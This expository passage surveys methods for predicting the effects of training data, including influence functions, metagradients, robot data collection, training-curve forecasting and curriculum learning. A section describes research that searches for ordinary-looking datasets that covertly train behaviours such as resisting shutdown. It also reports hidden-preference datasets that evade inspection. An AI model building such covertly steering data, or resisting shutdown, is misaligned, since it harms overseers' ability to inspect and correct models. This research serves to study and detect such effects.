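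Simfluence also cannot represent what examples teach only in combination. If one example teaches that Paris is in France and another that France is in Europe, a model trained on both may learn that Paris is in Europe, which neither example would teach alone. This is the two-bit problem again, and a planner relying on Simfluence would make the same mistake as a greedy planner.

### Estimating an effect from gradients

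Gradient methods can score an example that the network has never trained on, as long as someone has the whole example, including its label. The gradient on an example lists how the loss on that example would change if each weight rose slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The simplest estimate of what one training step would do is

fall in test loss ≈ learning rate × (gradient on the training example · gradient on the test example)

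The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. If the two gradients point in mostly the same direction, a step that reduces the loss on the training example will also reduce the test loss.

The gradient method in the table, which did badly, is based on this estimate. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weights. It also scores each step separately, although later training can strengthen or undo what an example taught.

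Influence functions, which statisticians developed long before deep learning, address the final result directly. Give every training example an importance of 1, so that an importance of 0 means leaving it out. An example's influence is the rate at which the final test loss changes as its importance changes. The predicted loss after removing a group of examples is then

predicted loss = loss after training on everything − sum of the influences of the removed examples

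For simple models such as linear regression, a formula directly gives the influence of each training example. No such formula exists for neural networks, so researchers long relied on approximations, many using only the network's final weights. The resulting predictions often correlated only weakly with what happened when someone retrained the network on changed data.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

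A metagradient is the rate at which the result of training changes with a choice made before training. If the choice is how much weight to give each example, the metagradient is the exact influence function.

A model with a single weight shows what this adds. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the target in the current example. With targets of 4 and then 8, the weight goes from 0 to 2 to 5. Without the first example, it would go from 0 to 4. The first example therefore raised the final weight by only 1, although its own step moved the weight by 2, because the second step undid half of that change. The metagradient for the first example is exactly 1, because the calculation accounts for the second step's effect on that change. For the second example it is 3, which is also correct, since the weight would have ended at 2 without that example.

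In the same model, subtracting both metagradient influences from 5 predicts a final weight of 1 if the model trains on neither example, but the weight would have stayed at 0. Metagradients still add influences linearly, so their predictions become less reliable as the change in the data gets larger.

For a real network, the program works backwards from the final loss. At each step, it calculates how a change in the weights would have affected the final loss, and uses this to find the contribution of each example in the batch. It needs the weights from every step, in reverse order, and storing them all would take far too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves the weights at a few points and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest. For 1,000 training steps,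 it could keep about 30 sets of weights at a time instead of 1,000, but would run about four times as many steps. The reruns have to reproduce the original run exactly, so the order of the data and every other random choice must stay fixed.

Metagradients predicted the results of retraining very well. In each of many trials in *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the network, and compared its loss on a test example with the predicted loss. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.96 for a small image classifier, where earlier methods reached 0.25, and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. Unlike the Simfluence test, this one compares different sets of training data, as a planner must.

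Accuracy fell as they removed more data. In similar tests, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*) found that the correlation for an image classifier dropped from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

Both studies also kept the random choices fixed when they retrained, so they predicted what one particular run would have produced with different data. Someone who trains a fresh model with added data will get different random choices, and would need to average the predictions over several runs.

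The calculation for one test example takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one processor for the image classifier. It works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance doesn't greatly change its estimated effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients through standard training set-ups were often infinite. Changes such as widening the network and scaling down its final output fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy.

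### Selecting data with metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues used these scores to choose training sets. Their method, metagradient descent, starts with a random selection from a large pool. It trains a model on that selection, then estimates for every example in the pool whether adding a little more of it would raise or lower the loss on a target set. For a random share of the examples, it adds one copy of those that would lower the loss and removes one copy of those that would raise it. It then repeats the process with the new selection.

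One test of metagradient descent used DataComp, a competition in which entrants choose the training data for a model that matches images with captions, and the organisers fix everything else about the training. The score is the model's average over 38 benchmarks. At the smallest of the competition's four scales, metagradient descent beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten random selection.

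The gains were smaller when Engstrom and colleagues selected instruction data for Gemma-2B. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy was 41.2% after training on all the data, 41.8% with an earlier gradient-based selection method, and 42.5% with metagradient descent. On a set of reasoning tasks, training on all the data gave 35.2%, the earlier method did no better, and metagradient descent reached 36.7%. They suggest that fine-tuning data can change how a model reasons more than it adds to what the model knows.

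They also saw signs of overfitting. The method adjusted how many copies of each of 270,679 training examples to include, to reduce the loss on only a handful of target questions. The selected data can make a network better at those questions without making it better at the subject, so they used a separate set of questions to decide when to stop.

### Getting many scores from fewer runs

MAGIC repeats its backward calculation for every test example, so separate scores for 500 test questions would take as much computing as training the model 1,500 to 2,500 times.

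Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes, or replays, by measuring mixtures of the 500 questions. A replay can start from any weighted combination of the test losses, and it returns the same combination of the influence scores. Their method runs replays for 50 or 100 well-chosen mixtures and estimates each question's scores from the results. Each replay also needs an additional forward pass through the training. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing 1% of the data, averaged over the 500 questions.

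| Method | Replays | Image classifier | Story-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays spent on 50 single questions | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Chosen mixtures | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Chosen mixtures | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Exact calculation for every question | 500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With a fifth of the replays, the method reached about half the exact calculation's correlation. It uses a small number of replays much better than scoring single questions does, but its predictions are still far less accurate than the near-perfect ones that made metagradients attractive.

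Many planners don't need separate scores. A planner that aims to lower the average loss over all 500 questions can treat that average as a single mixture, and one replay then gives the exact influence of every training example on it. Metagradient descent relies on this. Other mixtures are useful when a planner needs to identify which questions each item would help with, for instance to avoid buying several datasets that fix the same weakness.

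Other work from 2026 tries to reduce the computation in a different way. Many of the older, approximate methods need one or two extra passes over the training data before they can score anything, which often takes longer than the fine-tuning itself. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids these passes by keeping compressed copies of the gradients that training already calculates and normally discards. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, ran gradient-based attribution on a 7-billion-parameter language model without changing the program that trained it.

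Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that if training is stable in a specific mathematical sense, one can predict a model's outputs after deleting any given subset of its training data, to any desired accuracy. Preparing to make these predictions takes longer than ordinary training by a factor that grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much computing and storage. Gunn tested the stability assumption in a minimal set of experiments on a very small language model, so nobody yet knows how well it holds for large ones.

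### Deciding which robot demonstrations to collect

All these methods score data that already exist. In robotics, a person often has to guide the robot through each demonstration by hand, so researchers would like to know which demonstrations are worth the effort before collecting them.

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) addressed the easier task of selecting training data from existing robot recordings. It judged data by how closely the trained robot's actions matched a few demonstrations of the target task, because counting successes in real trials is slow and the trials cannot be differentiated through. In a simulated test, selecting data by this measure gave only a slightly lower success rate than selecting by actual success, and about seven times the success rate of training on everything.

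The data it selected were hard to recognise by eye because the most helpful and most harmful recordings often looked alike, showing the same kind of robot in a similar scene. Similar scenes can call for quite different movements, which may explain this. A method that picks recordings by visual similarity would have trouble telling the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

GUILD, described by Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, moves the same calculation to before most of the data exist. It is meant for a robot that will work somewhere researchers can't easily collect data, such as a customer's home, when they do have other kitchens and offices to practise in. They also have a few demonstrations of the target task. The system works as follows:

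1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, sees pictures and a description of the target task and of the available rooms. It proposes several related tasks, such as putting a towel in a different drawer.
2. People, or a scripted program in simulation, collect five or six demonstrations of each proposed task.
3. The system trains the robot's network on everything collected so far and uses metagradients to estimate how each demonstration affects the error on the target task. It averages these scores for each proposed task.
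4. People collect a small batch of further demonstrations of the task with the best average.
5. The system recalculates all the scores with the new data included, and chooses again.

Occasionally, the vision-language model receives the tasks ranked by score and proposes new ones. The real-world experiments ran for 20 collection rounds, with new proposals after the third and ninth.

The researchers compared GUILD with passive collection, in which the same vision-language model proposed tasks and people collected equal amounts of data for each. GUILD had the higher success rate on all four real-world target tasks, including putting a cup in a sink and pouring from a bowl, and improved the average by about 25%. The researchers tested each robot 20 times per task, so each task's result has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. In a separate experiment with a fixed collection of 49 tasks,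 training on data chosen by GUILD also gave better results than training on the whole collection.

In simulation, GUILD matched or beat every alternative on three target tasks. The closest alternative took far more computing because it trained separate networks on growing amounts of data from groups of tasks to see which improved fastest. Giving the vision-language model the ranking raised GUILD's average success rate from 59.2% to 64.9%, though nearly all of the gain came from one task.

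Eight roboticists, whose experience ranged from one year to more than five, also planned what to collect for the simulated tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations. GUILD beat their average, which was about the same as the result of passive collection. Two experts planned collection for the real robot, and GUILD again did better on average. Individual experts sometimes beat GUILD on particular tasks, but those who did well on one task often did poorly on another.

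The comparison somewhat favoured GUILD, because it recalculated its scores after every batch, while the roboticists made one plan at the start and received no feedback. The result is good evidence that adjusting a plan to measured effects works better than relying on an expert's initial judgement. An expert who could also train and test the robot between batches might do much better.

The researchers also tested whether GUILD's scores predict success. They averaged the scores over each of several datasets collected by different methods, then compared the averages with how well the trained robots performed. The rank correlation was 0.75 for one target task and 0.78 for another, but −0.23 for the third, where all the datasets gave fairly similar success rates. The scores seem able to distinguish good data from poor data, but may not be precise enough to rank datasets of similar quality.

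The calculation is practical here because each round of scoring takes 10 to 15 minutes on four processors, while collecting the next batch on the real robot takes 15 to 30 minutes of a person's time.

### Why the estimate looks only one step ahead

GUILD scores a task by estimating how much the robot would improve if the demonstrations of that task counted slightly more, given everything else in the current dataset. The hundredth demonstration of a task usually teaches less than the tenth, so the scores become out of date as people collect more. Dass and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations in small batches and recalculate the scores between them. Smaller batches keep the scores more accurate but require more computing.

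GUILD is a greedy learner because it always collects more of whichever task currently has the best score. This could be a problem for two tasks that help only in combination, like the two hidden bits. Suppose the benefit is proportional to the number of demonstrations of one task multiplied by the number of the other. If the dataset has none of either, adding a few demonstrations of one task does nothing, so a greedy learner would never start. If it already has five of each, adding more of either one helps, and this can be seen in the slopes. GUILD can therefore avoid some failures of greedy learning by first collecting a few demonstrations of every proposed task, but only if the vision-language model proposes both tasks.

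Those initial demonstrations are also unavoidable because the system scores a task by averaging the influence of its demonstrations, and it calculates each demonstration's influence from a training run that included it. The vision-language model can guess that a task with no demonstrations looks relevant, but the system can't calculate the task's effect until someone has collected some.

With the settings used in most of the real-world experiments, people collected 72 demonstrations to try out new tasks (six for each of four tasks, on three occasions) and another 120 based on the scores. More than a third of the demonstrations therefore went into finding out which tasks were useful. Some of those were for tasks that turned out to help very little, and a reliable forecast from the task descriptions could have ruled these tasks out in advance.

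## Forecasting the results of training from a description

Metagradients predict the effect of training data very well, but only for data that already exist, and the calculation takes longer than the training. People who choose data usually read a sample of the dataset, check the training settings, and form an opinion of what the trained model will be like. A language model that could do this reliably could compare hundreds of datasets in the time one training run takes, and could assess datasets that nobody has collected yet.

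Several groups tested such forecasts in 2026. In almost all of the tests, the forecaster predicted how another model would turn out, usually a much smaller one, and not how training would change the forecaster itself. A model that forecasts other models' training well may forecast its own about as well, because in the self-prediction experiments described earlier, models rarely predicted themselves better than an outsider with the same information could. A bigger worry is that the training runs in these tests are far smaller than the ones that produce leading models.

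### Forecasting a run from its beginning

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, built a benchmark called TEA LEAVES from the records of 682 real training runs of language models. It has 150 runs of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text), 150 of fine-tuning, 150 of reinforcement learning, and 232 of various kinds that individual users had posted online. For each run, the forecaster sees the first 20% of the loss or reward curve, along with the settings, a description of the experiment and extracts from the training code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points, the last at the end of the run.

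The researchers compare each forecast with a very lazy one, which is that the curve will stay at its last observed value:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

If repeating the last value has an average error of 0.50 and a forecast has an average error of 0.17, the forecast has a skill of 0.66. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast worse than repeating the last value has a negative skill. To combine runs, the researchers take the geometric mean of the error ratios.

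| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Users' own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Best curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on loss curves, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the other two best scores. The best curve fitter on loss curves was LC-PFN, a neural network trained to continue learning curves, which gets no description of the experiment. It did nearly as well as the language models, so most of their skill on loss curves probably comes from the regular shape of the curves rather than from understanding the set-up. Reward curves are noisier, and the description helped more with those. Adding the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill on reward curves from 0.33 to 0.43, which accounts for a third of its lead over the best curve fitter. The text had mixed effects on loss curves, and it lowered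 Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning runs by 0.19.

Examples of similar runs helped much more. For 125 questions about loss curves, the researchers searched 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few settings). Adding the three complete curves to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt cut its error by 39%. With only 17 past runs to search, the reduction was 10% and could have been chance. A purely numerical method given the same three curves did about as well, so the gain may have little to do with understanding language.

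By contrast, giving the models a programming environment and a literature search cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed their skill by at most 0.11. This suggests that a system forecasting its own training would benefit more from good records of its past runs than from extra time to investigate each new one.

No method reliably warned that a run was about to fail. The researchers mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When the forecasters saw the curve up to 2% of the planned training before the failure, the best language models had a ranking score of 0.73. When the curve stopped 10% before the failure, the score was between 0.61 and 0.67. In a more realistic test, which allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, language models with all the available information caught 36% of the failures, and a simple statistical model of the curves caught 41%.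 The only monitor that did better tracked the measure the researchers had used to define many of the failures. The loss and reward may contain little advance warning, in which case a monitor would need to use the gradients or the model's outputs instead.

### A change that the early curve does not show

A forecaster can do well on most of TEA LEAVES by extending the curve. To test whether models can also predict the effect of a change they have only read about, Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model 72 times. The runs used three learning rates, two schedules for reducing the learning rate at the end, and six random starts. In half of the runs, a code change also froze the embeddings, the part of the network that turns words into numbers, after step 150. The freeze and the schedules took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the forecasters could not detect them from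 the part of the curve they saw.

The 36 resulting pairs of runs differed only in the freeze. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark would have been right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the freeze would raise the final loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116.

All 36 pairs involve the same code change, so a forecaster could get a perfect score just by knowing that freezing the embeddings raises the loss. The accurate estimate of how much the loss rises is stronger evidence, because a forecaster could know that fact and still get the amount wrong. On 33 pairs that differed in the schedule, where the answer is less obvious, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

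Models also seem better at recognising the effects of a setting than at predicting them. The strongest models correctly matched two finished curves to two unlabelled sets of settings in 82% to 86% of cases. When the researchers instead used the models' own forecasts to match the settings to the curves, accuracy was near chance.

Even imperfect forecasts can save compute. In ten pretraining sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol read the first 20% of every run and chose one run per sweep to finish. On average, the gap between the loss of its choice and that of the best run was at most 1% of the sweep's range of losses. Keeping the runs that were ahead at that point would have required finishing a quarter of them in one group of sweeps, and half in the other, to do as well. Compared with that rule, the forecasts saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the training compute. In a sweep of eight runs, this method still uses 30%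 of the compute needed to finish all eight, mostly to train the other seven runs to the 20% mark. The forecasts gave no such advantage in fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning sweeps, which are closer to what a system that keeps improving an existing model would do.

### Datasets with unexpected side effects

A developer choosing training data also needs to know what side effects the data will have. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers had found only a few dozen such cases, by accident or by careful design. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for more.

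The search starts from a target behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed, or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. The system looks for about 150 prompts and replies that produce this behaviour when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trains on them. The data should also look ordinary, and a reader should not expect the effect. One of the four search methods works like selective breeding:

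1. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and the system generates data from each description.
2. The system fine-tunes the small model on each dataset and measures how often the target behaviour appears.
3. Other models judge how natural the data look and how easy the effect is to guess.
4. The best descriptions survive, and a language model makes small edits to them to produce the next generation.

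Another method trains a data generator, using gradients to reward examples that push the small model towards the behaviour. The remaining two methods rewrite or filter existing data. Because a search can exploit its own judge's mistakes, a stronger judge rechecked the 9,119 candidates and confirmed the effect in 6,575 of them, across eight behaviours. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

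About 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters. Such effects must depend largely on the data, so reading the data could help a forecaster predict them. Side effects that none of three language models could pick from a list appeared in all five other models only 53% of the time, compared with 84% for those the language models picked correctly.

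In a separate study, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets between them. For each dataset they read, they chose its side effect from a list of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task.

| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the data produced | Named the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

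Random guessing gets 50% in the first column because most datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, and Ye and colleagues counted any of them as correct. This rule also raises GPT-5.6 Sol's score. When the model did not name the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets produced. A forecaster that always gave this answer, without reading the data, would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. The second column is better evidence that the model learned something from reading the data, since its score of 57% is far above both the 12.5% expected from random guessing and the researchers' 21%.

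A real developer has no list of eight behaviours to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the datasets and wrote four guesses of its own, for 19% of the collection none of them matched the target. Larger models were not reliably better at predicting the effects, so progress may depend on training models for this task, which the new collection makes possible. Forecasts cannot be perfect, because some side effects did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training on the same data.

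### Imitating training inside the model

GPT-5.6 Sol was forecasting the behaviour of a much smaller model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead use the same model that is going to be trained. They don't ask for its opinion of the data. They alter its internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it reads, to imitate what training might do:

1. Run the model on each training example and record every layer's activations at the last word or word fragment.
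2. Average these over all the examples, which gives one list of numbers for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. While it answers, add the averages to its activations, multiplied by a scaling factor.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question, and use this as the forecast.

The weights never change. For Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds on one processor, and fine-tuning took between 1,700 and 2,500 seconds.

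The main test used datasets built to give a model a hidden preference. People and language models had removed any example that seemed related to that preference, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, which read the data, detected anything. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
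| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change. For New York, the method predicted that the preference would grow, but training nearly eliminated it. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method correctly predicted an increased preference for pandas, but its forecast was 23% and the actual figure after training was 63%.

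These results probably make the method look better than it would be in practice. Wang and colleagues tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result, but nobody knows the right factor in advance. In a more detailed test on the Reagan data, using 32 examples, the forecast was 18.8% with a factor of 1 and 21.4% with a factor of 2, but only 3.2% with a factor of 3, because pushing the activations that far makes the model produce nonsense. This may also explain why the method underestimates big changes, since the model breaks down before the imitation gets as strong as real training.

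Forecasting only the direction of a change would still help a developer, who could check for that change after training. But the developer has to give the method the right test question. They would miss the preference for pandas, for example, if they didn't think to ask about favourite animals.

### Adding a short trial run

Training for a few minutes is a compromise between reading the data and training on all of it. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to forecast the results of fine-tuning. It calculates 14 features of the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how poorly a reference model predicts the text. It then trains the model for 100 steps and calculates ten more features, such as how steadily the loss falls. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs uses these features to predict the fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice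 test of general knowledge.

The researchers collected the results of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model and kept 370 of them for testing.

| Information used | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Early loss, extended in a straight line | 7.43 |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 |
| Results of smaller models | 2.11 |
| Dataset and trial-run features | 1.47 |

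Combining features of the data with features from the start of training gives a much better forecast than using either kind alone, so each kind lacks some of the relevant information. The first 100 training steps took about eight minutes, and continuing to 200 barely improved the forecast.

The low error partly reflects how much the runs differed. Based on the paper's figures, their final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. One run ended at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Telling such failures from successes is valuable but fairly easy. Fully training only the runs predicted to score at least 55% would save 58% of the computing and keep 94.5% of the runs that actually reached that score.

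Finding the best runs is harder. Only 2.9% of the runs reached 70%, but TuneAhead selected 8.8%, so fewer than a third of its selections were that good. These numbers are rough because they rest on about eleven successful runs, but a planner picking the best dataset from a good collection would face the same difficulty.

A new base model also needs its own records of fine-tuning runs. When the system learned from about 400 runs of Llama-3-8B, its error was 5.02 points. Someone has to complete hundreds of fine-tuning runs before the system can help avoid any.

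Three of the same researchers examine how good such forecasts could ever be. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the average squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

error after watching c steps = L + V(c)

L is the error that would remain even if the forecaster watched the whole run. V(c) is the extra error from watching only c steps. One argument, based on a standard theory of how random noise averages out during training, is that V(c) eventually shrinks no faster than K / c^α, where K and α depend on the task. At that rate, halving V(c) takes twice as many steps if α is 1 and 16 times as many if α is 0.25. A trial run should stop when the expected reduction in error from the next step is too small to justify the computing.

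A forecast from a description alone is made without observing any training steps, and how well it can work depends on the task. For judging whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion, the data and the base model nearly determine the result before training starts. For school mathematics problems, a good forecast is possible in principle, but it requires a long trial run because the early steps provide little information. If many of the labels are wrong, even a long trial may not help much.

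L depends on what the forecaster can observe. Anyone who could test the finished model would know its score almost exactly, so L partly reflects the limits of the loss curves and summary statistics used in forecasts that take little compute. Finding out how predictable a task is also takes a lot of training. The researchers ran each task 1,500 times at each trial length and used the variation between runs as a stand-in for the forecasting error. A planner can use their categories as a rough guide but cannot repeat that procedure for every new dataset.

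### Choosing the next experiment

Forecasts also matter for choosing experiments, since there is little point in running one whose result is already predictable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as selecting pretraining data. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent writes and runs the code and reports the result, and the model then designs the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of one processor's time or five days have passed.

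The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions without AI advice. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard for judging the models. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a result and a model reached it in 10, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The researchers' AI-based review classed no idea from either the models or the experts as entirely new. Both groups mostly combined known methods.

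Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly on 1,173 experiments from these attempts, some designed by people and some by models. A model read each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the score. The researchers divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next. Predicting that the score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.56. Because repeated runs of the same experiment give different scores, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21.

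This forecasting error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, while models' efficiency at choosing experiments has risen much faster. The two scales are hard to compare, but better numerical forecasts are probably not the main reason for the rise in efficiency. A model can also become more efficient by starting from sensible ideas and responding well to the results.

In one variation, the researchers made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down numerical predictions and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the uncertainty range included the possibility of no improvement. It also read more of the literature, so the predictions may not have caused any gain.

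The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for improvement. A planner that learns from such results may draw the wrong lesson about what worked.

### Judging proposals that nobody has carried out

Models do much worse at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences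 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about ten points in either direction, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Agreement rose to 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

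Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. TASTE and TasteVal can give very different results for the same model. On four of the TasteVal problems, Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best human attempts.

One likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal gives the model many attempts, while in TASTE the model makes one choice and never sees a result. If each idea has a 20% chance of improving the result, the chance that at least one of ten quick experiments works is 89%, even if the model cannot tell beforehand which one.

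Another experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn supports this explanation. On four of their problems, they hid the scoring method, so the models had to invent their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had known the scoring method, so the lower figures underestimate how the models would compare with experts who didn't know it.

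The tests also judge success differently. TasteVal compares measured results, while TASTE compares opinions about proposals that nobody has carried out. A model that disagrees with the researchers may sometimes be right. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought both the researchers and the models needed more time and resources to form a considered view. The researchers agreed more after discussion, but there was no way to tell from this whether they had become more accurate.

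A system choosing its own training will sometimes be able to try an exercise and test itself an hour later. It can then tolerate poor forecasts, because the results will soon correct them. At other times it will have to commit months of computing to one dataset. The forecast matters far more in that case, and the evidence that current models can make that kind of judgement is much weaker.

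## Choosing what to practise from expected progress

A system that can test itself soon after an exercise can practise in short rounds, record its results, and use them to decide what to practise next. Some systems choose tasks by learning progress, which is how much practice changes their success at a task. Others choose problems that they currently solve about half the time. Both rules take far less computing than predicting the effect of training, but both can miss what the system most needs to practise.

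### Past progress as a substitute for future progress

A planner wants to know how much better the system would get at a goal if it practised:

learning progress = P(success after k more attempts at the goal) − P(success now)

To measure expected progress exactly, someone would have to copy the system once for every goal, let each copy practise, and test it. With 25,000 goals and 100 attempts at each, that takes 2.5 million attempts before the system chooses a goal. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) explain in *MAGELLAN* that most methods therefore use past progress, which is success now minus success k attempts ago. They mention one recent exception, a Bayesian model that predicts progress.

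Past progress on a skill is a good guide to future progress while the skill improves at a steady rate, but it fails when one skill depends on another. Suppose a system is learning arithmetic in rounds of practice.

| Skill | Success a round ago | Success now | Success after a round of practising it | Past progress | Future progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit multiplication | 40% | 90% | 95% | 50 points | 5 points |
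| Long multiplication | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0 points | 60 points |

Long multiplication stayed at zero because the system could not yet multiply single digits. Now it can, and a round of practice would raise long multiplication to 60%. But a system that divides its practice time in proportion to past progress would spend all of it on single digits. It would do the same in the next round, since a gain of 5 points is still more than zero. Such systems usually set aside some practice for goals picked at random, and only that practice would reveal that long multiplication has become learnable.

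Many systems also use the absolute value of past progress, so that a fall in success counts as much as a rise. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that renewed practice may be useful if success at a task has recently fallen. However, this measure also counts chance variation as progress. If a system solves a task half the time and never improves, its success rates in two samples of 20 attempts will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

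### Curiosity and the television screen

The idea of seeking progress comes from research on artificial curiosity. A simple way to make a machine curious is to reward it for finding things it predicts badly. The usual objection is that such a machine would watch a television showing random static for ever. If every pixel is black or white with equal probability, even the best predictor gets half of them wrong on average, so the machine would keep being rewarded for watching.

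In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a machine for improving its predictions. Suppose the machine can watch a television or play with a toy, and practice cuts its errors about the toy from 30% to 5% but doesn't reduce its errors about the television. The machine then plays with the toy, because only the toy earns it a reward. Once its errors about the toy stop falling, the reward stops too, and the machine moves on. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built this idea into a robot dog, which explored a baby's play mat by choosing the kinds of activity where its predictions were improving fastest.

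In the experiments of Karamcheti and colleagues, the photograph questions that misled active learning were much like the television, because more labels did not make the network more confident in its answers. A learner that tracked its progress would have detected this, but only after receiving some of the labels.

### How MAGELLAN estimates progress

Tracking progress is easy with ten activities and hard with thousands of goals, most of which the system has never tried. MAGELLAN, which Oudeyer helped to develop, uses a language model's grasp of which goals are similar to spread what it learns from one goal to others. The agent is itself a small language model of 248 million parameters, which acts in a text-based world and learns by reinforcement. Each round works as follows:

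1. A second copy of the language model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it estimates the agent's chance of success.
2. The system compares this estimate with one from an older saved version of the estimator. The absolute difference is the estimated learning progress.
3. The system picks a goal to practise, with a probability proportional to its estimated progress. At first it picks every goal at random instead, and the share of random picks falls gradually to 20%.
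4. The agent attempts the goal, and reinforcement learning updates it.
5. The system trains the estimator on the results of recent attempts, and saves the new version.

Training the estimator on one goal also changes its estimates for goals with similar descriptions. This worked only when the researchers also trained the language model inside the estimator. Results were poor when they trained only the small network on top of it.

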